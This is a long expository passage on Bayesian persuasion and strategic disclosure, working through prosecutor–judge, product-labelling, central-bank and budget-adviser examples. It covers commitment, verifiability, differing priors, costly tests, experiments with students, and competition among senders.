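### Why the judge gains nothing

Without an investigation, the judge is right about the 700 innocent defendants, so her expected payoff is 0.7. With the prosecutor's investigation, she is right about the 300 guilty people she convicts and the 400 innocent people she acquits, so her expected payoff is still 0.7. She makes 300 mistakes either way. Without the investigation she acquits 300 guilty people, and with it she convicts 300 innocent ones. Both kinds of mistake lower her payoff equally.

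The judge gains nothing from the investigation because a report of guilt leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting. She would do just as well to acquit everyone, as she would have done without the investigation. She can't lose on average either, because she could always ignore the report. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that people who are systematically harmed by persuasion may not be fully rational.

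A stricter judge gets a more accurate investigation but still gains nothing by her own standard. If she thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9. The prosecutor can then get only 33 innocent people convicted along with the 300 guilty ones, and the judge is again indifferent between convicting and acquitting the people she convicts.

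The judge may do better if there is a limit on how many people she can convict. If the prosecutor slightly prefers convicting a guilty person to convicting an innocent one, and the court can convict at most 300 of the 1,000 defendants, he wants all 300 to be guilty. He therefore chooses an investigation that finds the truth, and the judge's payoff rises to 1. Su, Kempe and Subramanian (2021), in *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals*, prove that with a partly aligned sender and two states, tighter limits never hurt the receiver under very mild conditions. Tighter limits can hurt the receiver when there are more than two states.

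### Finding the best test

The prosecutor's problem looks hard because he can choose among endless investigations. Kamenica and Gentzkow simplify it by looking only at the posteriors that an investigation produces. He can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, and Bayes' rule gives the test that does so:

P(message | state) = P(state | message) × P(message) / P(state).

For example, suppose the prosecutor wants the judge's posterior probability of guilt to be 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. These must average to the prior, 0.3, and they do. The investigation then has to accuse an innocent defendant with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7.

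The next table compares several investigations.

| Judge's possible posteriors | Defendants she convicts | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 only (no investigation) | 0% | 0.70 |
| 0 and 1 (the whole truth) | 30% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 33% | 0.70 |
| 0 and 0.6 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 60% | 0.70 |

We can find the best investigation by drawing a graph with the judge's posterior along the bottom and the prosecutor's payoff up the side. His payoff is 0 until the posterior reaches 0.5, where it jumps to 1 and stays there. An investigation with two possible results gives two points, and if you join them with a straight line, the line's height at the prior of 0.3 is his average payoff. For an investigation that finds the truth, the line runs from the bottom left corner to the top right, so his average payoff is 0.3. The best line runs from the bottom left corner to the top of the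 jump, which gives him 0.6.

Repeating this for every prior gives a line that rises from 0 to 1 as the prior goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. This line is the *concave envelope* of the prosecutor's payoff, the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never falls below the payoff. In general, the height of the envelope at the prior is the most a sender can get from any test. The sender gains from persuasion when the envelope is above his payoff at the prior, which in this example means any prior between 0 and 0.5.

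A sender never needs a test with more possible results than the receiver has actions. If two results lead the receiver to take the same action, the sender can merge them into one recommendation, and the receiver will still follow it.

With more than three states the graph is hard to draw, and plotting the seller's payoff against the buyer's expected value instead can overstate how much he can sell. Suppose a car's value to a buyer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she buys if she expects at least 0.7. The seller's best test drive reveals only whether the value is above 0.4. Values above 0.4 average 0.7, so 60% of buyers buy, compared with 30% if the test drive revealed everything. On the simpler graph, the envelope at her initial expectation of 0.5 is 0.5/0.7, which wrongly suggests that he could sell to 71% of buyers. That would require everyone who didn't buy to expect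 a value of 0, but hardly any buyers value the car that little.

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the envelope method in the 1960s while advising the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to Kamenica, they worried that American negotiating strategy might reveal the nature of the US arsenal to the Russians. For decades, economists used the method to study repeated games but not to design tests.

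### When to reveal everything, something or nothing

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when the receiver has a limited number of actions, persuasion helps the sender if there is some news he would want to share if he had it, and if the receiver strictly prefers her default action at the prior. Like the maker with his lenient test, the prosecutor then loses nothing when a result lowers the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty. If the prior were above 0.5, the judge would convict everyone by default, and the prosecutor would have no reason to investigate.

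So a sender may reveal less when the receiver's preferences are closer to his. If the judge were willing to convict at a 0.25 probability of guilt, the prosecutor would get every conviction without investigating.

The shape of the payoff curve determines how much the sender reveals. If the curve bends downwards everywhere, it is its own envelope, so he gains nothing by revealing information. If it bends upwards everywhere, he reveals everything.

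Lobbying can produce either case. Suppose a politician wants to set a policy equal to the state ω, which is between 0 and 1. A lobby wants the policy to be αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed target above 1 and α measures how far its wishes follow the facts. Each side loses the square of the distance from its preferred policy. If the lobby funds a public study, the politician sets the policy at m, the value of ω she expects after reading it. The only part of the lobby's average payoff that the study can change is

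(2α − 1) × the average of m².

A more informative study spreads out the values of m and so raises the average of m². The lobby therefore funds a study that reveals everything if α is above 1/2 and no study if α is below 1/2, however extreme the target ω* is.

This is why the department head in the budget example would commit to telling the truth if he could. He wants a fixed amount more than the project needs, so the budget he wants changes one for one with what it needs, however large his bias is.

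Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that real industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry, whereas the lobby in this example never funds a slanted study. They suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that funders may be able to distort the results afterwards, or that funders' payoffs may differ from those in the example.

### What commitment requires

The judge must know which investigation the prosecutor chose, she must see the result whatever it is, and he must be unable to fake it. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) separates these three parts of the assumption, which matter to different degrees.

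Suppose first that he sees the result in private and can report whatever he likes. His reports are then cheap talk. He would say that the investigation had accused the 400 defendants it cleared, so the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. He would lose 600 convictions because he can't commit to reporting the results truthfully.

Now suppose he can hide a result but not fake one, and she knows which investigation he ran. She would read a missing report as bad news for him, as in a disclosure game, so the outcome is the same as with full commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this in general.

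Hiding results does more damage if the judge doesn't know which investigations the prosecutor has run. He could repeat the investigation when it cleared someone and report only the accusation. With two independent attempts, he would accuse 1 − (4/7)² = 67% of innocent defendants, or 471 people. Only 39% of the people he accused would be guilty, so a judge who suspected this would acquit them all. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) studies a sender who can run such hidden tests after a public one. Arieli and Stewart give conditions under which secret testing leaves the sender no worse off, because he can choose a test with stronger favourable results.

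He has no reason to investigate further in public. The people his first investigation cleared are certainly innocent, and the judge will convict the rest without more evidence.

Several institutions come close to meeting these requirements. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the defendant, and they would willingly disclose evidence against him. The ruling leaves them free to decide what to look for, which is the choice the model studies. But a prosecutor can't control everything the judge learns, because if an unexpected witness comes forward with evidence that helps the defendant, the prosecutor has to disclose that too.

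A school can commit to a grading policy even if it already knows how able each student is, because the policy is public and applies to many students at once. If employers can see only how many students get each grade, the school might still change which students get which grades. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) analyses this weaker form of commitment. In other cases the receiver watches the test herself, as when a customer tries a limited version of a program.

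Kamenica also describes a model of speeding by Edward Lazear (2006), in which the police are the sender. Suppose 30 officers can each watch one mile of a 100-mile road, and the fine for speeding on a mile is twice what a driver gains from it. A driver then obeys the limit wherever the chance of a patrol is at least 1/2. If the officers spread themselves at random over the whole road, she speeds everywhere. If they always watch the same 30 miles, she obeys only there. But if they announce 60 miles and patrol a random half of them each day, she obeys on all 60. The numbers match those in the prosecutor example, with patrolled miles in place of guilty defendants.

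Both rules involve randomness. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a sender who can do as well with cheap talk as with commitment can do equally well with a rule that involves no randomness. The prosecutor has no such rule, because without randomness he could get at most 30% of defendants convicted.

The model gives an upper limit on what a sender can achieve even when he can't commit to a test. A rational judge's posteriors average to her prior whatever the rules of communication, so no prosecutor could persuade her to convict more than 60% of defendants.

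### When the two sides start from different beliefs

The prosecutor and the judge agree that 30% of defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor privately believed that 60% were guilty, he would choose the same investigation, because the judge's belief determines how many innocent people he can accuse. But he would expect 0.6 + 0.4 × 3/7 = 77% of defendants to be convicted, while the judge would expect 60% to be convicted.

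With three or more states, disagreement can give a sender a reason to run a test he would otherwise skip. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, give the example of a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The project's benefit to her agency is 1, 1.5 or 2, and her effort equals the benefit she expects.

| Benefit | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
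|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

She expects a benefit of 1.7, and he expects 1.1. If they had the same prior, no test could change her average effort. Because their priors differ, he expects a test that revealed the exact benefit to lower her effort to 1.1 on average, which might seem a reason not to run any test.

He can instead run a pilot that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, her effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, she thinks the benefit is probably 2, and her effort rises to (0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2)/0.6 = 1.83. He gives the second result a probability of 0.9, so he expects her effort to average 1.8. She gives it only 0.6, so she expects an average of 1.7.

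The pilot works because it groups the best outcome with the worst. He thinks "not 1.5" almost certainly means 1, but she takes it as good news. Kartik, Lee and Suen found that people expect evidence to pull others towards their own view, but this finding doesn't apply here because it requires results that can be ranked from bad news to good.

Alonso and Câmara prove that such a test exists for almost every pair of priors, even if the sender's and receiver's interests are directly opposed, when there are at least three states, the receiver's action equals the value she expects, and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with her action. However, the sender calculates his gain using his own prior. If the bureaucrat's prior is the accurate one, the pilot leaves her average effort at 1.7 and the politician gains nothing.

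Even if the sender and receiver have different priors, both accept how often the test gives each result in each state. Anyone who knows the two priors and one side's posterior can therefore work out the other's, so disagreement doesn't let the sender produce new combinations of beliefs.

### Costly investigations and better-informed judges

We have assumed so far that the prosecutor can run any investigation for free. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) notes that in practice costs may limit how informative a test can be. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this case can be handled by redefining the state as whatever the most informative available test would find. "Guilty" would then mean that the best available investigation would point to guilt.

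*Costly Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2013) covers costs that rise gradually with the quality of the investigation. It assumes that an investigation costs k times the expected reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, calculated from even odds. The envelope method still works once the cost is subtracted from the sender's payoff at each posterior. When k is 2, proving that someone is innocent is too expensive. The prosecutor's best investigation clears 28% of guilty defendants and 69% of innocent ones, and the judge convicts 43% of all defendants. When k is 10, the prosecutor doesn't investigate. The judge's payoff is 0.7 in every case, because the prosecutor's evidence never makes her strictly prefer to convict. In other examples, higher costs can make the receiver either better or worse off.

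The judge can gain if the prosecutor doesn't know how much it takes to convince her. Suppose half of all judges convict when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, the other half only when it is at least 0.8, and he can't tell which kind he faces. An investigation aimed at the first kind would get 60% of defendants convicted by half of the judges, or 30% overall. He chooses one aimed at the stricter kind, because every judge then convicts 300/0.8 = 375 of the 1,000 defendants, or 37.5%. The stricter judges are indifferent when they convict, and gain nothing. The more lenient judges are now right about 300 of the people they convict and all 625 they acquit, so their payoff rises from 0.7 to 0.925.

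A second source of information can help the judge too, even if it is unreliable. Suppose she can consult an expert after seeing the prosecutor's report, and he is right 60% of the time, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Alone, the expert is useless to her, because a "guilty" from him would raise her belief only from 0.3 to 0.39, and she needs 0.5 to convict. But if the prosecutor's accusation raises her belief to exactly 0.5, she will acquit when the expert disagrees. The prosecutor therefore does best to accuse fewer innocent people, so that an accused defendant is guilty with probability 0.6. She then convicts even if the expert disagrees. Convictions fall from 60% to 50%, and her payoff rises to 0.8.

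The expert's opinion never changes her verdict, and she gains only because she could have consulted him. She may gain much more if she can instead choose among several senders after seeing what each offers. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) finds that she then gets all the benefit of the information when the senders are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences.

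## Partial commitment and partial verifiability

A prosecutor who can fake his results gets nobody convicted, while one bound to report them truthfully gets 60% of defendants convicted. Many senders are only partly bound in this way. A school may make exceptions to its grading policy for a few students, and a company may keep most, but not all, of its pledges to publish test results.

Fréchette and colleagues represent the degree of commitment by a probability, ρ. In the safe-product example, the maker first announces a rule for labelling his products. He learns whether a product is safe and can then secretly choose a different label. With probability ρ the buyer sees the label produced by the announced rule, and otherwise she sees the one he chose afterwards. She knows the rule and ρ, but she can't tell whether the label she sees came from the rule. At ρ = 0 the game is cheap talk or a disclosure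 game, and at ρ = 1 it is Bayesian persuasion.

### How much commitment is enough

Suppose first that nobody can check the labels. Whenever the maker can revise a label, he writes "safe". The most he can do to offset this is announce that he will otherwise be completely honest. The "safe" label then goes on all 100 safe products and 200(1 − ρ) of the 200 unsafe ones. The buyer trusts it only if no more than 100 unsafe products carry it, so ρ must be at least 1/2. If ρ is lower, no announcement can persuade her, and he sells nothing.

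When ρ is above 1/2, the seller doesn't need to announce complete honesty. At ρ = 0.8, he mislabels 40 unsafe products through revisions, so his announced rule can let him mislabel 60 of the other 160 unsafe products. He then sells 200 products in total, as many as with full commitment.

Now suppose he can leave a product unlabelled but can't put a false label on it. When he can revise, he labels safe products "safe" and leaves unsafe ones blank. To sell any unsafe products, he has to make blank ones attractive, so he announces that he will leave safe products blank and label unsafe ones "unsafe". This gives 100ρ safe blanks and at least 200(1 − ρ) unsafe ones. At least half the blanks can be safe only if ρ is at least 2/3. If ρ is lower, the buyer treats a blank as unsafe and learns everything.

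| ρ | Sales if labels are unverifiable | Sales if labels are verifiable | Buyer's gain per product if verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 100 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 100 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 180 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The maker always wants to reveal only part of what he knows, and commitment helps him do so. Without it, the buyer would learn nothing from unverifiable labels and everything from verifiable ones. Commitment therefore gives her more information when labels are unverifiable and less when they are verifiable. The extra information does not raise her expected payoff, just as the prosecutor's report did not raise the judge's.

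These results depend on a tie-breaking assumption when ρ is between 1/2 and 2/3. At ρ = 0.6, a maker revising the label of a safe product could leave it blank if the buyer would buy blanks anyway. All 100 safe products would then be blank, and he could sell 100 unsafe ones alongside them. Fréchette and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the maker of a safe product tells the truth when he would make the sale either way.

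### What students did with the power to commit

Fréchette and colleagues tested the model on 384 New York University undergraduates, using the urn with one red ball and two blue ones. Guessing red takes the place of buying. Senders used sliders to set how often they would send each message for each colour. The six versions of the game combined verifiable or unverifiable messages with a ρ of 0.2, 0.8 or 1. Each student played one version for 25 rounds and was randomly rematched after each. The main analysis uses the last ten rounds.

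The researchers measured informativeness by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfectly rational receiver would make. This correlation is 0 if the messages are no use to her and 1 if they always lead her to the right guess.

At ρ = 0.8, senders using unverifiable messages announced strategies with an informativeness of 0.43, but when the same senders could revise them, informativeness fell to 0.02. With verifiable messages, it rose from 0.83 to 0.99. Both changes are in the direction the theory predicts, towards saying nothing useful when messages are unverifiable and towards full disclosure when they are verifiable. Receivers seem to have expected this. They responded strongly to the announced rule when it was binding, and hardly at all when ρ was 0.2.

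Overall informativeness also moved in the right direction as ρ rose, but by less than predicted.

| | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Unverifiable, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The largest surprise, in the last column, is that senders with full commitment were far more informative when they couldn't lie, even though verifiability should make no difference in that case.

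Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to senders who ignored their power to commit. At ρ = 0.8 with unverifiable messages, about 30% of strategies amounted to sending "red" whatever the colour, in both the announcement and the revision. With verifiable messages, about 33% amounted to proving red balls and staying silent about blue ones in both stages. Each of these is the best strategy for a sender who can't commit at all. The first reveals nothing to the receiver and the second reveals everything, so ignoring commitment lowers informativeness when messages are unverifiable and raises it when they are verifiable. Strategies close to the theoretical optimum made up 46% of the total with unverifiable messages and 23% with verifiable ones.

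Other explanations fit less well. A dislike of lying would make senders more informative than predicted when messages were unverifiable, but with high commitment they were less informative. Receivers also made mistakes, but if senders had responded optimally to those mistakes, the figures under full commitment would have been 0.60 and 0.75, a gap about a third as large as the one observed. A statistical model that combines the observed types of sender with random errors reproduces 70% to 80% of the gap, but it takes those types from the same data, separately for each version, so it describes the gap better than it explains it. Some of the senders who always sent "red" may not have understood the sliders.

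In an extra version with full commitment and only two messages, nearly nine in ten receivers behaved most of the time as if they guessed red whenever their belief in red exceeded a fixed threshold. Only a quarter had a threshold within five percentage points of the rational one. Receivers also reacted to the wording of the message. When the evidence made red at least as likely as blue, they guessed red 62% of the time if the message was "red" and 38% if it was "blue", though a rational receiver would have guessed red in both cases.

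Another version changed the payoffs so that a rational receiver would guess red only if she was at least 75% sure. Senders gave more information, but the increase was again smaller than the theory predicts.

### When a less credible sender reveals more

The clear contrast in the safe-product example depends on having only two states and two actions. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) gives an example with three actions in which less commitment leads to more information, even though nobody can check the sender's claims.

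A country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. In a good economy the firm earns 1 from a large investment and 3/4 from a small one. In a bad economy it loses 1 from a large investment and 1/4 from a small one. It therefore makes a large investment if it is at least 3/4 sure that the economy is good, a small one if it is between 1/4 and 3/4 sure, and otherwise none. A large investment is worth 2 to the leader and a small one 1. She decides how the central bank will prepare its report, but the bank may not be independent, in which case she chooses the message herself after learning the state of the economy.

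If the bank is always independent, her best report gives good news in three quarters of good economies and one quarter of bad ones. The firm makes a large investment after good news. After bad news it still makes a small one, because the economy is good in a quarter of those cases. Investment averages 1.5.

Now suppose the bank is independent only two thirds of the time. The leader orders good news whenever she interferes, so a third of bad economies get it regardless of the official report. Good news will then make the firm 3/4 sure that the economy is good only if every good economy gets it too. The leader can no longer soften bad news by having some good economies receive it, so she asks the bank for a completely accurate report.

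| Chance that the bank is independent | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 or more | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Less than 2/3 | 1 | 0.25 |

The firm does best when the bank is just independent enough for its good news to be believable. Lipnowski and colleagues call this "productive mistrust". It can't happen in the safe-product example with unverifiable labels, because bad news from a maker with full commitment already reveals the worst. The leader's bad news leaves out some information, so she can reveal more when her credibility falls.

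The table also shows what they call a collapse of trust. If the chance of independence falls slightly below 2/3, even a completely accurate official report can't make good news convincing, and average investment drops from 1.33 to 1. In the safe-product example, sales fall from 200 to 0 when ρ drops below 1/2. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that whenever commitment can be valuable to the sender, there is some prior and some level of credibility at which such a drop occurs. The drop rarely occurs at full credibility, so the results for full commitment usually still hold if there is a small doubt about whether the sender is bound.

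### What a track record can enforce

Even if nothing formally binds the maker to a rule, buyers may be able to hold him to it by watching what he does over time. Suppose they can count how many products he labels "safe" but never find out which of them were safe. He can then depart from his rule without being noticed only by swapping labels between products, like the school when employers see only how many students get each grade. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) uses a model with this restriction to work out what senders can achieve through repeated cheap talk.

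The maker in our example has no reason to swap labels, because he gains equally from every sale. But suppose he keeps whatever he doesn't sell and has more use for safe products than unsafe ones. He would then rather sell the unsafe ones, so he would move the "safe" labels onto them without changing the number of "safe" labels. *Credible Persuasion* shows that when the two sides' interests conflict in this way, the sender can't convey any information.

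Buyers can judge a maker on his record if they later learn which of his claims were true. *Persuasion for the long run* studies a sender, here the maker, whose only reason to be accurate is to protect his public record. His ideal rule calls half of all unsafe products safe. If buyers see every false claim, he will call every unsafe product safe unless each false claim costs him future sales. He then loses those sales even when he follows the rule, because the rule includes false claims. A coarser record, such as the share of his claims that proved true over a long period, avoids this problem because buyers can judge him on the average. The paper finds that such records can support the full-commitment outcome without any loss to him.

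### Proof in place of commitment

A sender who can prove what he says sometimes does not need commitment. In the earlier car example, the seller's best test drive revealed only whether the value was above 0.4, and 60% of buyers bought.

Suppose there is no test drive, but the seller knows the car's value and can prove any true statement about it. If every seller whose car is worth more than 0.4 proves only that, the buyer expects the car to be worth 0.7, which is just enough for her to buy. A seller whose car is worth 0.3 can't prove this, and one whose car is worth 0.9 would gain nothing by proving its exact value, since she is already buying. In the five-grade example, by contrast, proving a higher grade earned the maker a higher price.

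Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, work out when this is possible for a sender who always wants a higher action and a receiver with finitely many actions. There must be an outcome that is optimal under commitment and meets two conditions:

- Each state leads to one particular action for certain.
- In each state, the sender does at least as well as he would by proving the state.

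The prosecutor's best investigation fails the first condition, because it leads to the conviction of three in seven innocent defendants. If he knew that a defendant was innocent and could choose which message to send, he would always send the one that led to conviction. The leader's best report fails both conditions. A good economy sometimes leads to only a small investment, and a leader who could prove that the economy was good would do so and get a large one.

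Titova and Zhang prove that if the receiver has only two actions and the state can vary continuously, the sender can get his full-commitment payoff in some equilibrium. With a finite number of states, he can get close to it if each state is unlikely enough.

More detailed facts can therefore help a sender to be vague. Suppose that all 300 of the prosecutor's guilty defendants were near the scene of the crime, but only 300 of the 700 innocent ones were. A prosecutor who knows everything can prove that these 600 defendants were nearby and say nothing more. The judge is then willing to convict all 600, just as she was when he committed to an investigation in advance.

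These equilibria are fragile because they require senders with the best evidence not to show it. If every seller whose car was worth at least 0.7 proved its value, those who proved only "more than 0.4" would have cars worth 0.55 on average, and the buyer would refuse them. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, with sales of 30%. It is the only equilibrium if senders tell the whole truth whenever doing so leaves them no worse off, as Fréchette and colleagues assume for makers of safe products.

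### Limited misreporting by a sender who chooses what to learn

The sender in Titova and Zhang's model already knows the state, but in Escudé's model of secret learning and limited misreporting, he starts out knowing no more than the receiver and can run any test for free.

The outcome depends on whether the sender can prove a claim that would leave him better off than he was at the start, even if the receiver reads it as skeptically as possible. If he can, being able to misreport gains him nothing, and he can influence her only by choosing what not to find out.

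Suppose the maker of the possibly unsafe product is in this position. The next table shows what happens as he becomes able to prove more. Each row adds one kind of proof to those above.

| What he can prove | Products sold out of 300 | Buyer's gain per product |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| That the product is certainly safe | 100 | 0.33 |
| That it is at least 80% likely to be safe | 125 | 0.25 |
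| That it is at least 50% likely to be safe | 200 | 0 |

If the seller can prove only that a product is certainly safe, he can't sell anything without finding out which products are safe. If he can also prove that a product has an 80% chance of being safe, he does better with a test that passes 25 unsafe products along with the 100 safe ones. If he can prove a 50% chance, he can let 100 unsafe products pass, and he sells as many as if he had publicly committed to a test.

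More verifiability therefore works like more commitment here, helping the maker and, beyond the second row, hurting the buyer. Escudé proves that the receiver does best when the sender can prove only the most favourable conclusion. In the model of Fréchette and colleagues, the maker can't avoid knowing whether his product is safe, so verifiability makes communication more informative unless commitment is complete.

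Weak proof may be useless. If the maker can prove only that a product is at least 40% likely to be safe, a skeptical buyer won't buy it, so the maker has no reason to test. When no available proof is strong enough, making claims more verifiable can even hurt some senders. Because the receiver can't see which test the sender ran, a change in what the sender can prove may lead her to suspect something worse behind a claim she used to accept.

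## Competing senders and paid advocates

So far the receiver has heard from one sender, but courts hear from two sides and buyers hear from several makers. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) notes that the belief that competition brings out more information has motivated free speech, media ownership rules and adversarial trials. In the models, a second sender can help the receiver a great deal, make no difference or leave the receiver worse off.

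### When someone always wants the truth known

A skeptical buyer in the five-grade example learns everything from one maker, so a second sender adds nothing. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that competition may be unnecessary when the decision maker reasons well and knows which facts matter and what the senders want. They also ask what competition can do for someone who lacks that skill or knowledge.

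Suppose a naive buyer values any product without a certificate at the average grade, 3. Makers of products graded 1 or 2 then stay silent, and she values their products at 3. Suppose a rival also holds a copy of each certificate and wants her to value the product as low as possible. The maker shows her any grade of 4 or 5, and the rival shows her any grade of 1 or 2. Only a grade of 3 can go undisclosed, so she values every product correctly without considering anyone's motives.

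The result doesn't depend on what she assumes about silence. If she took it to mean 4, the rival would also show a 3. The mayor in the bridge example can use the same method by hiring one consultant who wants a large bridge and one who wants a small one. If both have measured the traffic, one of them will correct any wrong guess she makes, and she doesn't need to know which consultant wants which bridge. In general, as Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result, if in each state some sender wants that state known, the receiver learns everything in the only equilibrium.

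Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can also help an unsophisticated decision maker who wants what is best for the parties. Suppose an arbitrator wants to maximize two parties' total gain. If she would choose wrongly without the facts, the right decision would give the parties a larger total gain, so at least one of them benefits from showing her the facts.

### When silence suits both sides

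Two rival heater makers will readily expose defects in each other's products. But if their type of heater may give off a harmful gas, and buyers who learned of it would buy from neither, both makers have an interest in keeping quiet about it. Makers of AI systems might likewise have a shared interest in keeping quiet about a hazard common to all their systems.

Suppose the gas is present in 20 of 100 such markets, and each maker has an independent 1/2 chance of having tested for it. Makers show clean results and hide bad ones. With one maker, buyers see a clean result in 40 markets and nothing in the other 60, of which 20 have the gas. With two makers, they see a clean result in 60 markets and nothing in the other 40, of which 20 have the gas.

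The second maker therefore raises the probability of gas after silence from 1/3 to 1/2. A sophisticated buyer gains because she can infer more from silence. A naive buyer still thinks the risk is 20%, so her belief is further from the truth than with one maker.

Even makers who could gain by exposing each other may stay silent if they fear a reply. Suppose two makers each know of a flaw in the other's heater. Each gains 2 by exposing the other's flaw and loses 3 if his own is exposed. If they had to decide simultaneously, both would speak and each would lose 1 overall. If each can always respond to the other, the first to speak also ends up losing 1, so neither speaks. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that competition can fail in this way when senders speak in turn.

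### A skeptical receiver may prefer senders who agree

When senders may be uninformed, a receiver who reasons well can do best with two who share the same extreme preference, rather than two with opposed preferences. Bhattacharya and Mukherjee showed this in a 2013 paper that Gentzkow and Kamenica cite.

Suppose half of all products are safe, and each of two senders independently has a 1/2 chance of holding proof of whether a product is safe. A buyer must judge each product safe or unsafe. A sophisticated buyer works out what silence means, while a naive buyer tosses a coin when she hears nothing. The table shows the results for 16 products.

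| Senders | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | No proof shown | Sophisticated buyer's mistakes | Naive buyer's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two friends of the maker | 6 | 0 | 2 safe, 8 unsafe | 2 | 5 |
| One friend and one rival | 4 | 4 | 4 safe, 4 unsafe | 4 | 4 |

If a product is safe, two friends of its maker will rarely both lack proof of that, so silence from both is strong evidence that the product is unsafe. When a friend and a rival are both silent, the rival's silence is evidence that the product is safe, which cancels out the evidence from the friend's silence.

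Opposing advocates don't cancel each other out if one side has more resources. Suppose a company and its neighbours dispute whether a factory is safe, and half of all such factories are safe. If a factory is safe, the company can prove it 90% of the time. If it is unsafe, the neighbours can prove it only 50% of the time, because they can afford fewer tests. Of 1,000 such factories, the company proves 450 safe and the neighbours prove 250 unsafe. Neither side has proof for the remaining 300, of which 50 are safe and 250 are unsafe.

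A judge who knows the two sides' resources rules against the company in all 300 cases and makes 50 mistakes. If she tossed a coin instead, she would make 150 mistakes, 125 of them in the company's favour. A neutral inspector who found the truth 70% of the time, the average for the two sides, would also leave 300 cases open, and she would get 150 of them wrong.

In 1998 Hyun Song Shin compared two opposed senders, each with independent evidence, with a neutral investigator. He showed that the senders always generate more information than a single piece of evidence that the receiver sees for herself. As Gentzkow and Kamenica note, the senders together get two draws of evidence, while the investigator gets only one.

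### Two advisers who cannot prove anything

Suppose the finance director from the cheap-talk example consults two officials who both know what a project needs. One wants $25,000 more than it needs, and the other wants $111,000 more. She might try funding the lower of the two requests. If the officials wrote their requests separately and either one was honest, the other would gain nothing by exaggerating, because the honest request would set the budget.

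In Krishna and Morgan (1999), *A Model of Expertise*, the advisers speak in turn and in public. If both want more, the first can exaggerate slightly, knowing that the second will go along. Krishna and Morgan prove that with two such advisers there is no equilibrium in which the receiver always learns the exact state. The table restates one of their examples in dollars.

| Whom she consults | Her typical error |
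|---|---|
| The less biased official | $91,000 |
| The more biased official | $182,000 |
| Both, if neither knows about the other | $90,000 |
| Both, if each knows about the other and both influence her | $157,000 |

The last row gives the most informative equilibrium of its kind. When she consults both officials, the more biased one's influence leaves every need above $342,000 in one group, whereas the less biased official alone would also separate needs above and below $600,000. She does best to consult only the less biased official. Krishna and Morgan prove this for any two advisers biased in the same direction, provided that a higher need never leads to a lower budget.

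Advisers with opposite biases can help the director far more. Suppose the department head wants $80,000 more than the department needs, and an auditor wants less than it needs. The auditor speaks first. The director follows the auditor's figure unless the head asks for at least $160,000 more, in which case she grants the head's request.

If the project needs $400,000 and the auditor says so, objecting would get the head at least $560,000. He wants $480,000, which is equally far from $400,000 and $560,000, so he gains nothing by objecting and agrees. If the auditor said $350,000 instead, the head would object and get $510,000. The auditor prefers $400,000 to that, and so tells the truth.

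This works for every need below $840,000. For greater needs, the head would have to ask for more than $1 million, which she knows no project needs, so she learns only that the need is high and sets the budget at $920,000. Her typical error is about $18,000, compared with $162,000 when she consults the head alone. If both advisers have biases of $500,000 or more in opposite directions, she learns nothing from either.

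Adding an adviser can also change what the existing one says. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader who can consult a loyal adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may drop the loyal adviser to keep the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, she eventually replaces the informed adviser.

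### Asking each adviser about the other's subject

Suppose a minister must set budgets for schools and the army. A teachers' union wants $300 million more for schools than she would think right, but agrees with her about the army. A general wants $500 million more for the army, but agrees with her about schools. Both know what schools and the army need. She can ask the union about the army and the general about schools, and ignore anything else they say. Neither then gains by lying, however large their biases are.

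Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that with several issues and more than one sender, full revelation is possible for almost any pattern of biases. With two issues and the squared losses used earlier, it is enough that the two senders' biases don't lie along the same line, even if both senders are biased on both issues. The minister can then let each sender's report affect her decision only in a direction in which he has no bias.

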